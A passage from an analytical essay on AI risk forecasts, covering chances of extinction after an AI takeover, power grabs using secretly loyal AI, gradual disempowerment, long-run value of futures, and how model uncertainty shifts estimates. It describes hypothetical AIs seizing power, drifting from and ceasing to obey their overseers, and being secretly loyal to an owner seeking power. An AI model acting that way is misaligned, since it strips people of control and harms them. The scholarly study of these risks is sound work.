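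One commenter thought this could change the result a lot. An AI that cared only slightly about people, or wanted to sell them to aliens, might choose whichever method used the fewest resources. It might store everyone as data for billions of years and run the copies only if a buyer appeared. By Greenblatt's definition of extinction, which covers only the 300 years after the takeover, an AI that had scanned people against their will and left them in storage would have killed them, though some people might call that survival.

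Greenblatt answered that storing people as scans wouldn't save the AIs much. The main drawback of protecting people is the delay while the AIs gather everyone up, which they would also have to do to scan them. Once they had the scans, running some of the copies would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. He therefore thinks that counting people scanned without consent as dead makes little difference to his numbers.

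People's consent to being uploaded could also be doubtful, because an AI might have created the situation that forced them to choose between a cramped shelter and a far better life as a computer program. Another commenter thought many people, including religious people who expect their souls to live on, would find being scanned and traded to aliens more frightening than death.

Soares accepts that AIs might sell copies of people to aliens, but doesn't think a basic warning needs to mention this. He thinks people who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone. He cares much more about losing the universe than about whether a few people survive in an alien zoo. A critic objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns the galaxies, so warnings shouldn't present death as almost certain if it isn't.

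### Combining the estimate with the chance of takeover

Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on takeover. He separately puts the chance of takeover at about 40%, the estimate compared with Shlegeris's and others' above. Together they give:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, then extinction | 0.40 × 0.25 | 10% |
| Takeover without extinction | 0.40 × 0.75 | 30% |
| No takeover | 1 − 0.40 | 60% |

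On the podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". With 35%, the three results become about 9%, 26% and 65%. He made the two estimates at different times, so combining them assumes that he hasn't changed his mind about how deadly a takeover would be.

The second row is mostly permanent disempowerment, but about 35% of people would still die in the average case, which is nearly three billion deaths in a population of eight billion. If extinction is included, a randomly chosen person would have about a 20% chance of dying because of a takeover.

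Greenblatt's earlier estimates show how uncertain the split is. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if they did, they would kill everyone, which made extinction 33% likely after a takeover. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which limits the chance of extinction to about 20% at most.

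The table below shows how the result depends on the chance that AIs have a motive to spare people. It assumes that everyone dies if AIs have no such motive. If they do have one, it keeps Greenblatt's 5% chance of extinction during the takeover and 4% chance of extinction from active motives, and treats these two risks as independent.

| Chance of a motive | Extinction given takeover | Takeover and extinction | Takeover without extinction |
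|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, Greenblatt's estimate | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| 50%, kindness but no trade | 54% | 22% | 18% |
| 10–15%, the sceptical reader's estimate | 86–91% | 35–36% | 4–5% |

Someone who accepts everything in Greenblatt's estimate except trade should therefore think that a takeover would more likely than not kill everyone.

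## What human control through the period of greatest danger would change

Greenblatt gives a 60% chance that misaligned AIs never take over, but not all of those futures would be good. Without a takeover, people could still fight a world war, end up under a permanent dictatorship or slowly lose their influence. They could also build a pleasant world that falls far short of what was possible. The value of keeping control depends on how likely these outcomes are without a takeover, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

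### How the dangerous years might end

The acute risk period lasts until the danger of an irreversible catastrophe from AI is low and stays low. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) works backwards from a good long-run future to explain how this period might end. Nobody yet knows what the best future would be, so people need a stable period in which to improve their knowledge and judgement before they choose one. They can't have that while AI might soon destroy the world, because they would have to make permanent decisions in a hurry. MIRI expects such decisions to be catastrophic, so the acute risk period has to end first.

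MIRI thought the most likely way to end the period of greatest danger was with a protective technology that an early AGI would help develop. The developers would give this AGI only the abilities it needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks, since each further ability would make it harder to align. They would have to understand how it solved problems, keep their work secret and be far enough ahead of their rivals to spend a long time on safety. In 2017 MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

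MIRI later changed its priorities. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) ranks policy and communications above research, and one aim is an agreement between major governments. Such an agreement could postpone the danger for a long time. It would remove the danger only if governments could enforce it forever or used the delay to make AI safe.

Others are more hopeful that a delay would be enough. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that people could probably solve alignment with enough time and effort. For example, developers can test an AI in many simulated emergencies and might learn to read its thoughts directly. But they might not take the time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a road map called Plan A, which *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents as a wish list rather than a prediction.

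The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls the goal "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, people have to keep reducing the risk after the worst years are over. If the risk fell to 10% a century and stayed there, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, over ten centuries and about 0.5% over fifty. But if the risk started at 10% and halved every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 81%.

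### What people mean by control

People who say that humans should stay in control may have any of these in mind:

- misaligned AIs don't take over
- no small group of people uses AI to seize power over everyone else
- humanity keeps a lasting ability to notice its mistakes and correct them

A world can achieve one of these and fail at another. If a dictator's AIs obey every order, the world has avoided an AI takeover, but only the dictator can correct mistakes. A hundred democracies might avoid both an AI takeover and a dictatorship, yet be unable to slow their AI companies down because each fears falling behind the others.

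In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" to mean a world that can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a world would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and careful decisions about the big questions. We can aim for viatopia without knowing what the best future looks like, which he thinks is fortunate because we have almost no idea.

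### When AIs obey and a few people take over

Better alignment could make it easier for people to seize power, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants will do so even if the owner wants to become a dictator. A president could order AI-run drones to arrest the opposition. The head of an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal, sell them to the armed forces and later use them to seize power. A country that built superintelligence a year before anyone else might disarm its rivals without much of a fight. None of them would need many human accomplices, who might refuse to help or reveal the plan.

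Such a regime could outlast any earlier one. Dictatorships can end when the dictator dies or the heirs quarrel, but AIs could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. A tyrant could make their rule permanent with the same technology that would let humanity protect itself permanently.

MIRI's 2017 plan shows how hard it is to separate protecting the world from ruling it. One project would get ahead of everyone else and use its AGI to stop others from building a deadly one. Yudkowsky expects that, even in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI, and that at least one of them would have to do something drastic in that time.

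A critic of the plan objected that such a group would become a kind of world government, that it would be tempted to use its AI for other purposes, and that the arrangement wouldn't be stable. The critic preferred to work out beforehand how an AI could discover and carry out what humanity really wants, so that whoever built the first AGI would know what to do with it. A defender replied that this would take as much control of the world and leave less time to think about where to steer it. The defender argued that a stable period would let the group debate the question with everyone else, and that with fast-running copies of human minds the debate might take only a few years.

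The defender is right that a rushed decision would be dangerous, but this reply doesn't show why the group would share its power once the debate was over. The defender admitted there would be serious moral hazards but thought accepting them was better than doing nothing about the spread of AGI.

Some people think human rule would be dangerous even without a coup. One reader of the 2025 essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* pointed out that humans carried out the worst colonial conquests, and that AI would make the gap between the strong and the weak much larger. On this view, people without power will be safe only if the most powerful AIs are more moral than people. Another reader expected a contest between people with obedient superintelligences to favour the most vicious, because whoever attacked first might win everything. Preventing this would require an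 agreement that stopped anyone from building weapons in secret. The same reader saw some hope, because the winners would be so rich that they could look after everyone else for almost nothing.

One critic of the gradual disempowerment paper thinks the scenario it describes would actually end in human rule. The critic argues that if AIs mostly don't lie to their owners and can't own property, their profits will go to shareholders, politicians or dictators, some of whom will become enormously rich. The critic asked for a plausible scenario in which nobody does. The paper's defenders doubt that nominal owners would have much real control.

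### How often would things go wrong without a takeover?

Christiano's 2023 breakdown gave takeover 22%, which leaves 78 percentage points for futures without one. Dividing his other estimates by 78% gives the chance of each outcome if AIs don't take over:

| Outcome | Original estimate | If there is no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Most people die in a war or other disaster | 9% | 12% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in another way | 15% | 19% |
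| Neither | 54% | 69% |

Christiano's figures therefore imply that about 31% of futures without a takeover would still go badly wrong within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. His 2026 estimates are for takeover and loss of control, so they don't show whether he would still accept the 31%.

Readers disagreed with Christiano in both directions. One put the chance that humanity would spoil its future at 80–90% rather than his 46%. If that reader also put the chance of takeover at 22%, humanity would spoil its future in 74–87% of the cases without a takeover. Another commenter, whose estimates were otherwise close to Christiano's, thought the world was robust and that people would have to actively try to derail it.

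Preventing every takeover would remove 22 percentage points of risk, but it would probably raise the chance of avoiding disaster by less than 15 points. A gain of about 15 points, from 54% to 69%, assumes that the worlds saved from takeover would go as well as the others. MacAskill, drawing on an argument by Philip Trammell, points out that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile. If the saved worlds went well only half the time, the gain would be 11 points, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 65%.

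Greenblatt is more optimistic about futures without a takeover, because he expects people to keep their power unless they choose to pass it to successors. Redwood Research's definition of takeover also excludes futures in which minds descended from humans, such as people's digital copies, hold an appreciable share of the power. Greenblatt's "no takeover" futures therefore include some very strange worlds, though people might be happy with them.

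For Greenblatt, then, most of the benefit comes from preventing takeover, and he thinks effort matters a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of takeover at 7% under the plan that needs the most political will, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Combining his estimates with the 31% from Christiano's shows how the mix of dangers would change:

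| | Takeover | Other disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any effort | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| The most ambitious plan | 7% | 29% | 64% |

In the second row, about four-fifths of the danger comes from something other than takeover. That share is probably too high, because a world that cooperated well enough to reduce the chance of takeover to 7% would probably also be better at avoiding wars. But the other dangers matter more as people get better at preventing takeover.

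Some forecasters already consider the other dangers larger than direct takeover. Charbel Raphael, an AI safety researcher, gave roughly a 40% chance to an outcome such as gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. He gave about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AIs, after accounting for efforts to prevent it. If the two don't overlap, the other dangers would occur in about 44% of futures without a direct takeover. The 44% can't simply replace Christiano's 31%, because it includes the loss of democracy, which a country can recover from.

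Nesov doubts that avoiding a takeover would make much difference by itself. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he assumes that if humanity has a future at all, it will live under the government of superintelligences, even if people align them perfectly. He doesn't think this has to be oppressive. He compares it to the laws of physics, which determine every movement of a person's body but still let people make their own decisions, as a superintelligence could. But he expects people to lose most of the universe, even to AIs they willingly put in charge. A forecast that covers only the period of greatest danger can't settle his disagreement with Greenblatt, which is about what happens after people hand over power.

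### How a gentle takeoff could still end in death

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* asks readers to assume that the early years go well. Its assumptions are roughly as follows:

- Nobody can get a worldwide halt or a centrally controlled takeoff.
- Superintelligences are moderately likely to be somewhat kind.
- Experiments on AIs of nearly human ability teach people a good deal about slightly more capable ones.
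- People keep enough control over superhuman AIs to build defences that catch runaway AIs.
- But nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the Solar System.

The author guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10–80 years later, and thinks 80 years very unrealistic even then. The guess covers more than extinction, since it includes people whom AIs turn into computer programs with doubtful consent and people who have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. The author also finds the starting assumptions very unrealistic, but adopts them because many people expect a similar future.

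The argument comes largely from the economist Robin Hanson. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and at least some will try to spread as fast as possible. Their descendants will tend to do the same. With no single authority over them all, the fastest-spreading AIs will end up with most of the resources, whatever the first AIs were like.

A simple example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 99.9% of AI-owned resources belong to AIs that protect people, and that those AIs increase their resources by 50% a year. The other 0.1% belong to AIs that ignore people's interests and double their resources every year. The AIs that ignore people's interests would have 2% of the total after ten years, 24% after twenty and 99% after forty.

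At first this might do no harm, because the Solar System would have plenty of unused matter and the Earth could remain a protected zone. The trouble would start when the unused matter ran out. For most of history, population grew until people had barely enough to live on. Hanson calls the present a "dream time", an unusual era in which wealth has grown faster than population and people are rich enough to be generous to outsiders. If AIs multiplied until resources were scarce again, those that still set some aside for humans would be at a disadvantage.

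The author also thinks it is hard for the strong not to take what they need from the weak, and gives an example from the computer game *Factorio*. The player has crashed on a planet and must build factories to get home. The only oil the author had found lay under a colony of native creatures. The author left them alone and eventually found oil elsewhere, but was surprised by how tempting it was to destroy them. A game is weak evidence, but the essay also gives real cases, such as the United States taking land from Native Americans and giving some poor land back once the country was secure.

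Two other accounts reach a similar conclusion. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans would be unlikely to survive for long after AIs gained control bit by bit, even if developers had worked out how to make each AI do what its user wants. In a scenario on Kulveit's page of short posts, people retire and keep only their titles, while AIs that are happy to serve them govern. Over the following years or decades, the AIs' values drift until the AIs stop listening to people.

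### Could the kind AIs prevent this?

One objection to the smooth-takeoff argument is that superintelligences would see the danger coming, and those that cared about people could agree on a permanent safeguard against ruthless expansion. The author accepts that such a safeguard would solve the problem, but only if the AIs agreed on it early. In the example above, the kind AIs have more than fifty times the resources of the ruthless ones for the first ten years, but their share falls below half during the twenty-fifth year. AIs that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people could also go through many generations in a year, and each generation might care a little less about people than the last.

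The safeguard would be dangerous. It would have to remain stronger than any possible challenger forever, yet be wise enough to allow good changes nobody has thought of. One reader compared planning it now to seeing a steam engine in 1712 and trying to design a path to a permanently good world. The reader thought nobody could have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and that any drastic plan would probably have made things worse. A central authority created today might also end up in the hands of cruel people. The author agreed that nobody can plan everything, but thought people could still see that some kinds of future lead to disaster.

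Other readers questioned the premises. One thought that AIs might turn out to be aligned even if nobody could prove it in advance. The author replied that the essay doesn't argue against this possibility. This is an important limit on the argument, because several of the researchers with middle-range estimates are hopeful for this reason. Another reader noted that if a region of space can be defended perfectly, or isn't worth attacking, then people who fall behind would survive but lose the rest of the universe, which would be permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

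A kind AI could also modify its own mind so that it never felt tempted to take from the weak. A sceptical reader objected that billionaires can already bind themselves in a similar way, by giving away most of their money, and few do. The author expected AIs to be much better than billionaires at changing themselves. But being able to change doesn't make them want to, so the objection still has some force.

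The argument gives a good reason to want lasting safeguards early, but much weaker support for the figure of 10–80 years. The example's timing depends on its invented growth rates. If the ruthless AIs expanded by 55% a year instead of 100%, they would need about 210 years to overtake the kind ones, which would leave far more time to agree on a safeguard. The author says there is a lot of model uncertainty and calls for only moderate confidence.

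### Surviving without doing nearly as well as possible

MacAskill thinks humanity could avoid all these disasters and still miss out on most of the value it could have achieved. He puts the chance of surviving this century at more than 80%, where surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of value through extinction, permanent disempowerment or a similar catastrophe. But he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve, on average, less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

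Using 80% and 10% as round figures, he compares two ways of making things better:

| Improvement | Calculation | Gain, as a share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival becomes certain | 0.20 × 0.10 | 2% |
| A surviving civilisation achieves everything it could | 0.80 × 0.90 | 72% |

The second gain is 36 times larger. Raising the average value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

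The 10% is an average value, not the chance of a near-best future, though it does limit that chance. If no surviving future is worse than nothing and the average is below 10%, then the chance of a near-best future given survival must be below 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. The chance of a mostly-great future must be below 20%. A very good future in which people keep their power could be much more likely than either, because it might still achieve only a small share of the possible value. (MacAskill uses the word "eutopia" only for near-best futures, so he wouldn't apply it to a future like that.)

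### Why one mistake could be so expensive

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, treats the value of a future as a product of several factors. The factors might be how much of the reachable universe people use, how many minds live there, how happy they are, how free they are and how fairly they treat each other. If a civilisation scored 70% on all five, it would achieve 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the possible value. To reach 90%, it would need to score about 98% on each. If any factor were zero, the future would have no value.

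This result depends on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, a civilisation that scored 70% on every factor would score 70% overall, and failing on one factor would lower the total by at most a fifth. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, since having twice as many minds does no good if their lives are worthless. It makes less sense for others, since most people wouldn't say that a happy, free civilisation was worthless because it had produced no art.

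People might also fail to notice their mistakes. Many slave-owning societies included thoughtful people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. A future civilisation might have abundant wealth and no disease or war, yet treat trillions of conscious computer programs as tools. Its citizens could believe they lived in utopia while most of the minds in their world suffered. They might also make the opposite mistake and fill the galaxies with programs that seemed happy but felt nothing.

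### Would people converge on a good future, or bargain for one?

People might still reach a near-best future if they aim for it, even if few possible futures are that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a small island. A ship's crew could still reach it by navigating well, or a few of them might get there in a smaller boat.

To reach a very good future, most people would have to agree about what is good, be right about it, and care enough to act on it. Wiser people with AI advisers might do all three. But they could also agree on something false, or learn what is right and still follow their own preferences instead. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 13%. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that future people are unlikely to reach such a future.

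Bargaining could let a minority with the right values shape nearly everything. If 90% of people want a long, comfortable life near the Sun and 10% want to fill the universe with flourishing lives, the majority might happily trade their claims to distant galaxies for help at home.

Bargaining works less well when groups want the same thing for different purposes. If one group wants to fill a galaxy with happy minds and another wants to leave it untouched, they can only divide it. Some people might also make threats, such as creating minds that suffer unless others meet their demands. If one person already owns everything, everyone else has nothing to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect the people with the best values to win by force, so preventing human power grabs matters even to someone who cares only about the very long run.

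A society run by AIs could achieve a near-best future, as they define it, if the AIs had the right moral views and acted on them. An AI takeover would then be bad mainly because the AIs that seized power would probably have poor values.

### Objections to aiming so high

Like MacAskill, Soares thinks survival would be far from enough. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, which he published in 2022, sets an even higher standard than a near-best future. It defines a "Strong Utopia" as at least 95% of the future's potential value. The full title adds that superintelligence is "far from sufficient". If superintelligence is necessary, humanity would also miss the amazing future if it kept control by banning superintelligence forever, so MIRI's proposed ban makes most sense as a long delay.

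A reader of Soares's essay asked whose idea of value the 95% refers to, and the same question applies to MacAskill's estimates. MacAskill answers that people who don't believe in objective moral truth can read "good" as whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. That makes the estimates meaningful for each person, but people might then prefer different futures, and there may be no single future that is near-best for all of them.

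Others think that an ordinary good future would be good enough. In a discussion of *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, one person called a superintelligence aligned with normal human values "a big win". Someone replied that such an outcome hardly matters in the calculation compared with a true utopia. That is correct if value keeps rising in proportion to the number of good lives, but it may be wrong if value levels off. Someone who thinks a flourishing Solar System would already achieve 95% of everything worth having will think a near-best future is much easier to reach than MacAskill does.

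MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that people may not know how to improve the long-run future. They can at least test whether an AI deceives its developers, but nobody can test whether a constitution will produce better values in a million years. A reader discussing Christiano's estimates similarly suspected that stopping humanity from driving itself crazy would be harder than preventing takeover, because that danger comes later, when far more capable AIs are already working on everything. Because of this objection, MacAskill claims only that improving the future is about as important as ensuring survival, even though his illustration makes the possible gain 36 times larger. He also accepts that duties to people alive today generally favour ensuring survival, and shares the worry that such abstract arguments can lead people astray.

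### What control removes, postpones and leaves

Keeping AIs under control through the acute risk period would affect some dangers much more than others:

| Danger | Effect of avoiding takeover in the acute risk period |
|---|---|
| The first AIs able to take over do so | Removed |
| Later, more capable AIs take over | Postponed, unless the safeguards last |
| Ruthless AIs gradually outgrow kind ones | Postponed, unless someone stops them early |
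| A small group of people seizes power | Left, and perhaps made more likely |
| War with AI-designed weapons | Left, unless ending the period also limits the weapons |
| Humanity makes a moral mistake it doesn't notice | Left, but with more time to discover it |

Christiano's 2023 estimates show why the second row matters. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15 points from AIs that humans build and 7 from smarter AIs that those AIs build. If people were certain to keep control of every AI they built themselves, the chance of takeover would be 7 out of 85, or about 8%. That is almost two-thirds lower, but people would still need safeguards that worked on AIs they hadn't designed and might not understand.

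The delay is worth most to a society that can still change its mind. Such a society could free its computer programs if it discovered after two hundred years that they were suffering. A dictator with perfectly obedient AIs could prevent this discovery by ordering them at the start never to let anyone raise the question.

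## How doubt about one's own model moves an estimate

Most forecasts of AI takeoff depend on the forecaster's model of how it will go, and that model could be wrong. When a forecaster gives extinction a 99% chance, they often mean that it is 99% likely if their reasoning is sound. To get an overall probability, they also have to estimate how likely their reasoning is to be wrong, and how likely extinction would be if it were.

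*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how the possibility of a flawed argument affects risk estimates for disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

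Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would end in retraction if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.
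- The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left one type of lithium out of their model of the explosion.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Forecasts of AI takeoff involve little difficult arithmetic, so they are more likely to fail in the first two ways.

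A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A 1999 analysis put the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and found the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year.

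### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) makes the same point with an imaginary election. A statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and no other information is available. Alexander would be far less confident of a win than that figure implies, because programmers write bugs and website staff attach the right number to the wrong candidate much more often than one time in a billion.

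Alexander argues that he would have given the incumbent a 50% chance without the model, so he should return to 50% if the model is worthless. This is his answer to the objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. If someone hallucinated an angel who announced the same odds, nobody would accept them on the grounds that they were as likely to be too low as too high.

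Just before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* explained why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. A more cautious assumption would have lowered this to about 95%. The rival site FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%, and *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024) notes that some people criticised it as too cautious because Clinton was consistently ahead in the polls. They had overlooked the possibility that the polls were wrong.

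Clinton lost. Her loss was about 17 times as likely under a 65% forecast as under a 98% one, so it was strong evidence for the more cautious model. It doesn't prove that the Princeton model was bad, since events with a 2% chance do happen.

### What doubt does to a high estimate and a low one

The general formula is:

P = w·p + (1 − w)·q

Here *w* is the chance that the model is sound, *p* is the probability it gives, and *q* is the probability of the same event if the model is wrong. Consider two invented forecasters, a pessimist and a sceptic:

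| | *p*, extinction if the model is sound | *w*, trust in the model | *q*, extinction if it is wrong | *P*, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 99% | 80% | 30% | 85% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |

The pessimist's estimate becomes 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.852, a fall of 14 percentage points. The sceptic's estimate becomes 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0059, which is only half a percentage point higher but about six times as large as before.

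Doubt moves each estimate towards *q*, which needn't be near 50%, because not knowing the answer doesn't make the odds even, as with MIRI's lottery player. If the sceptic thought extinction was only 0.01% likely when the model was wrong, doubt would slightly lower the sceptic's estimate.

The formula also shows how much trust an extreme estimate requires. With *p* at 99% and *q* at 30%, the pessimist would need to be 94% sure of the model to reach an overall 95%, the figure Soares gave The Times. To get down to Yann LeCun's reported 0.01%, a sceptic with *q* at 5% would have to be at least 99.8% sure of the model, even if the model put the risk of extinction at zero. At that level, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so changing *p* from one in a million to one in a trillion hardly affects the overall estimate.

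Physicists have run into the same problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. If there were a one in a million chance that the argument behind that figure was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^-12, which is still tiny but 10^28 times the original figure.

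Ord and colleagues point out that a small chance of error makes little difference to a moderate estimate, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. But in forecasts of AI takeoff, the chance of error can be very large. If someone's model implies a 10% chance of extinction, but they give the model only a 50% chance of being right and would estimate 30% if it were wrong, their overall estimate should be 20%, double the model's figure.

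### Mixing three confident models

A forecaster may have several models instead of one model and a vague alternative. Suppose the forecaster gives weight to three views of what will happen after takeoff. In the first, AIs have no reason to keep anyone alive. In the second, they spare people but keep nearly everything for themselves. In the third, people stay in control and use that control well.

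| Model | Weight | Extinction | Disempowerment | Eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AIs | 30% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Slightly kind AIs | 40% | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Lasting human control | 30% | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Mixture | | 32% | 35% | 33% |

The weighted average chance of extinction is 0.30 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% + 0.30 × 2%, or 31.6%. The forecaster's combined estimate is split almost evenly across the outcomes, although each model assigns at least 75% to one outcome.

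Someone who had never thought about AI might also divide their probability evenly, but they would respond to evidence very differently from the forecaster. Suppose researchers discover that advanced AIs lose all concern for people during training, a result four times as likely under the forecaster's first model as under either of the others. The first model's weight rises from 30% to 63%, and the forecaster's estimate for extinction rises from 32% to 59%. The person with no models wouldn't know how much to change their estimate.

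The even split also depends on the weights. If the forecaster gave the first model 60% and the others 20% each, extinction would be 56% likely. Readers who see only the final numbers can't tell whether a moderate estimate comes from one moderate model or from several extreme ones, so it would help if forecasters also published their models and weights.

### Joe Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives such a breakdown for one model. It concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. The AI must also make plans and understand how gaining power would help it carry them out. In 2021 Carlsmith gave these probabilities for what would happen by 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps are true:

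| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
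| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step only 40%, partly because developers might make a lot of progress by rejecting every AI that visibly sought power during training. The fifth step was also far from certain, because people could suffer a trillion dollars in damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, and still regain control.

The May 2022 note that raised the estimate to more than 10% gave no new probabilities for the individual steps, but readers can update the original ones. A reader who now considers the first two steps certain, because companies already build planning AIs and expect to build much better ones soon, would get almost 10% without changing the other four.

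Carlsmith describes three ways in which multiplying probabilities like this can mislead people:

1. It is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. By the fifth step, AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to stop them. Someone who thinks about how well today's world would cope may put the fifth step too low.
2. The result can depend on how many steps there are. If someone is reluctant to give any step more than 90%, six steps will bring the total down to 53% and twelve will bring it down to 28%.
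3. The catastrophe could happen in other ways. A company might release a dangerous AI by accident, for example. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

Using fewer steps can cause the opposite mistake, because it hides how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

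Carlsmith reported that their 2021 estimate varied from about 1% to 10% depending on mood, and that using low or high values for every step gave anything from 1% to 40%. Carlsmith also doubted the story as a whole because it felt like one very specific way for the future to go, and such stories usually turn out wrong. Another reason for doubt was that most of the people Carlsmith discussed it with were already worried about AI.

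### An interactive version of the argument

In 2023, a group of modellers rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for working with uncertain quantities. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or use those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate for catastrophe was about 9%.

Users can also make broader comparisons, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and decide how much weight to give them, which amounts to choosing *w* and *q*. Suppose someone gets 5% from the six steps and 20% from the comparisons. If they give the steps three times as much weight as the comparisons, their overall estimate is about 9%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would make the estimate 12.5%.

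In the Analytica model, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% when users entered their uncertainty about each step. This drop could be misread as evidence that knowing less about AI makes the world safer.

Two steps are enough to show the effect. If each is known to have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. Now suppose that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, independently of the other. The four equally likely values for the chance of both are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median has fallen to 9%, but the mean is still 25%.

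The effect is reversed for someone who, like Soares, thinks survival requires several steps. If humanity needed both steps in the example to survive, the median chance of disaster would rise from 75% to 91%, while the mean stayed at 75%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore changes the mean chance of disaster only if the steps are correlated or if the person also changes their average estimate for a step.

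### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) applies this kind of uncertainty to the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody could control. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, a third of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probabilities of six steps, similar to Carlsmith's, leading from the invention of AGI to such a catastrophe, with no deadline for when it would happen. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%.

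Bates reached this estimate by running 5,000 simulations and taking the geometric mean of the results. Each simulation picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Around 5% of the results were 50% or higher.

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of two numbers is half their sum. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, and it is much closer to the smaller number when the two are far apart. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%. The arithmetic mean is about 25%, while the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.005), or 5%. (Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities, which would give 6.6% here.)

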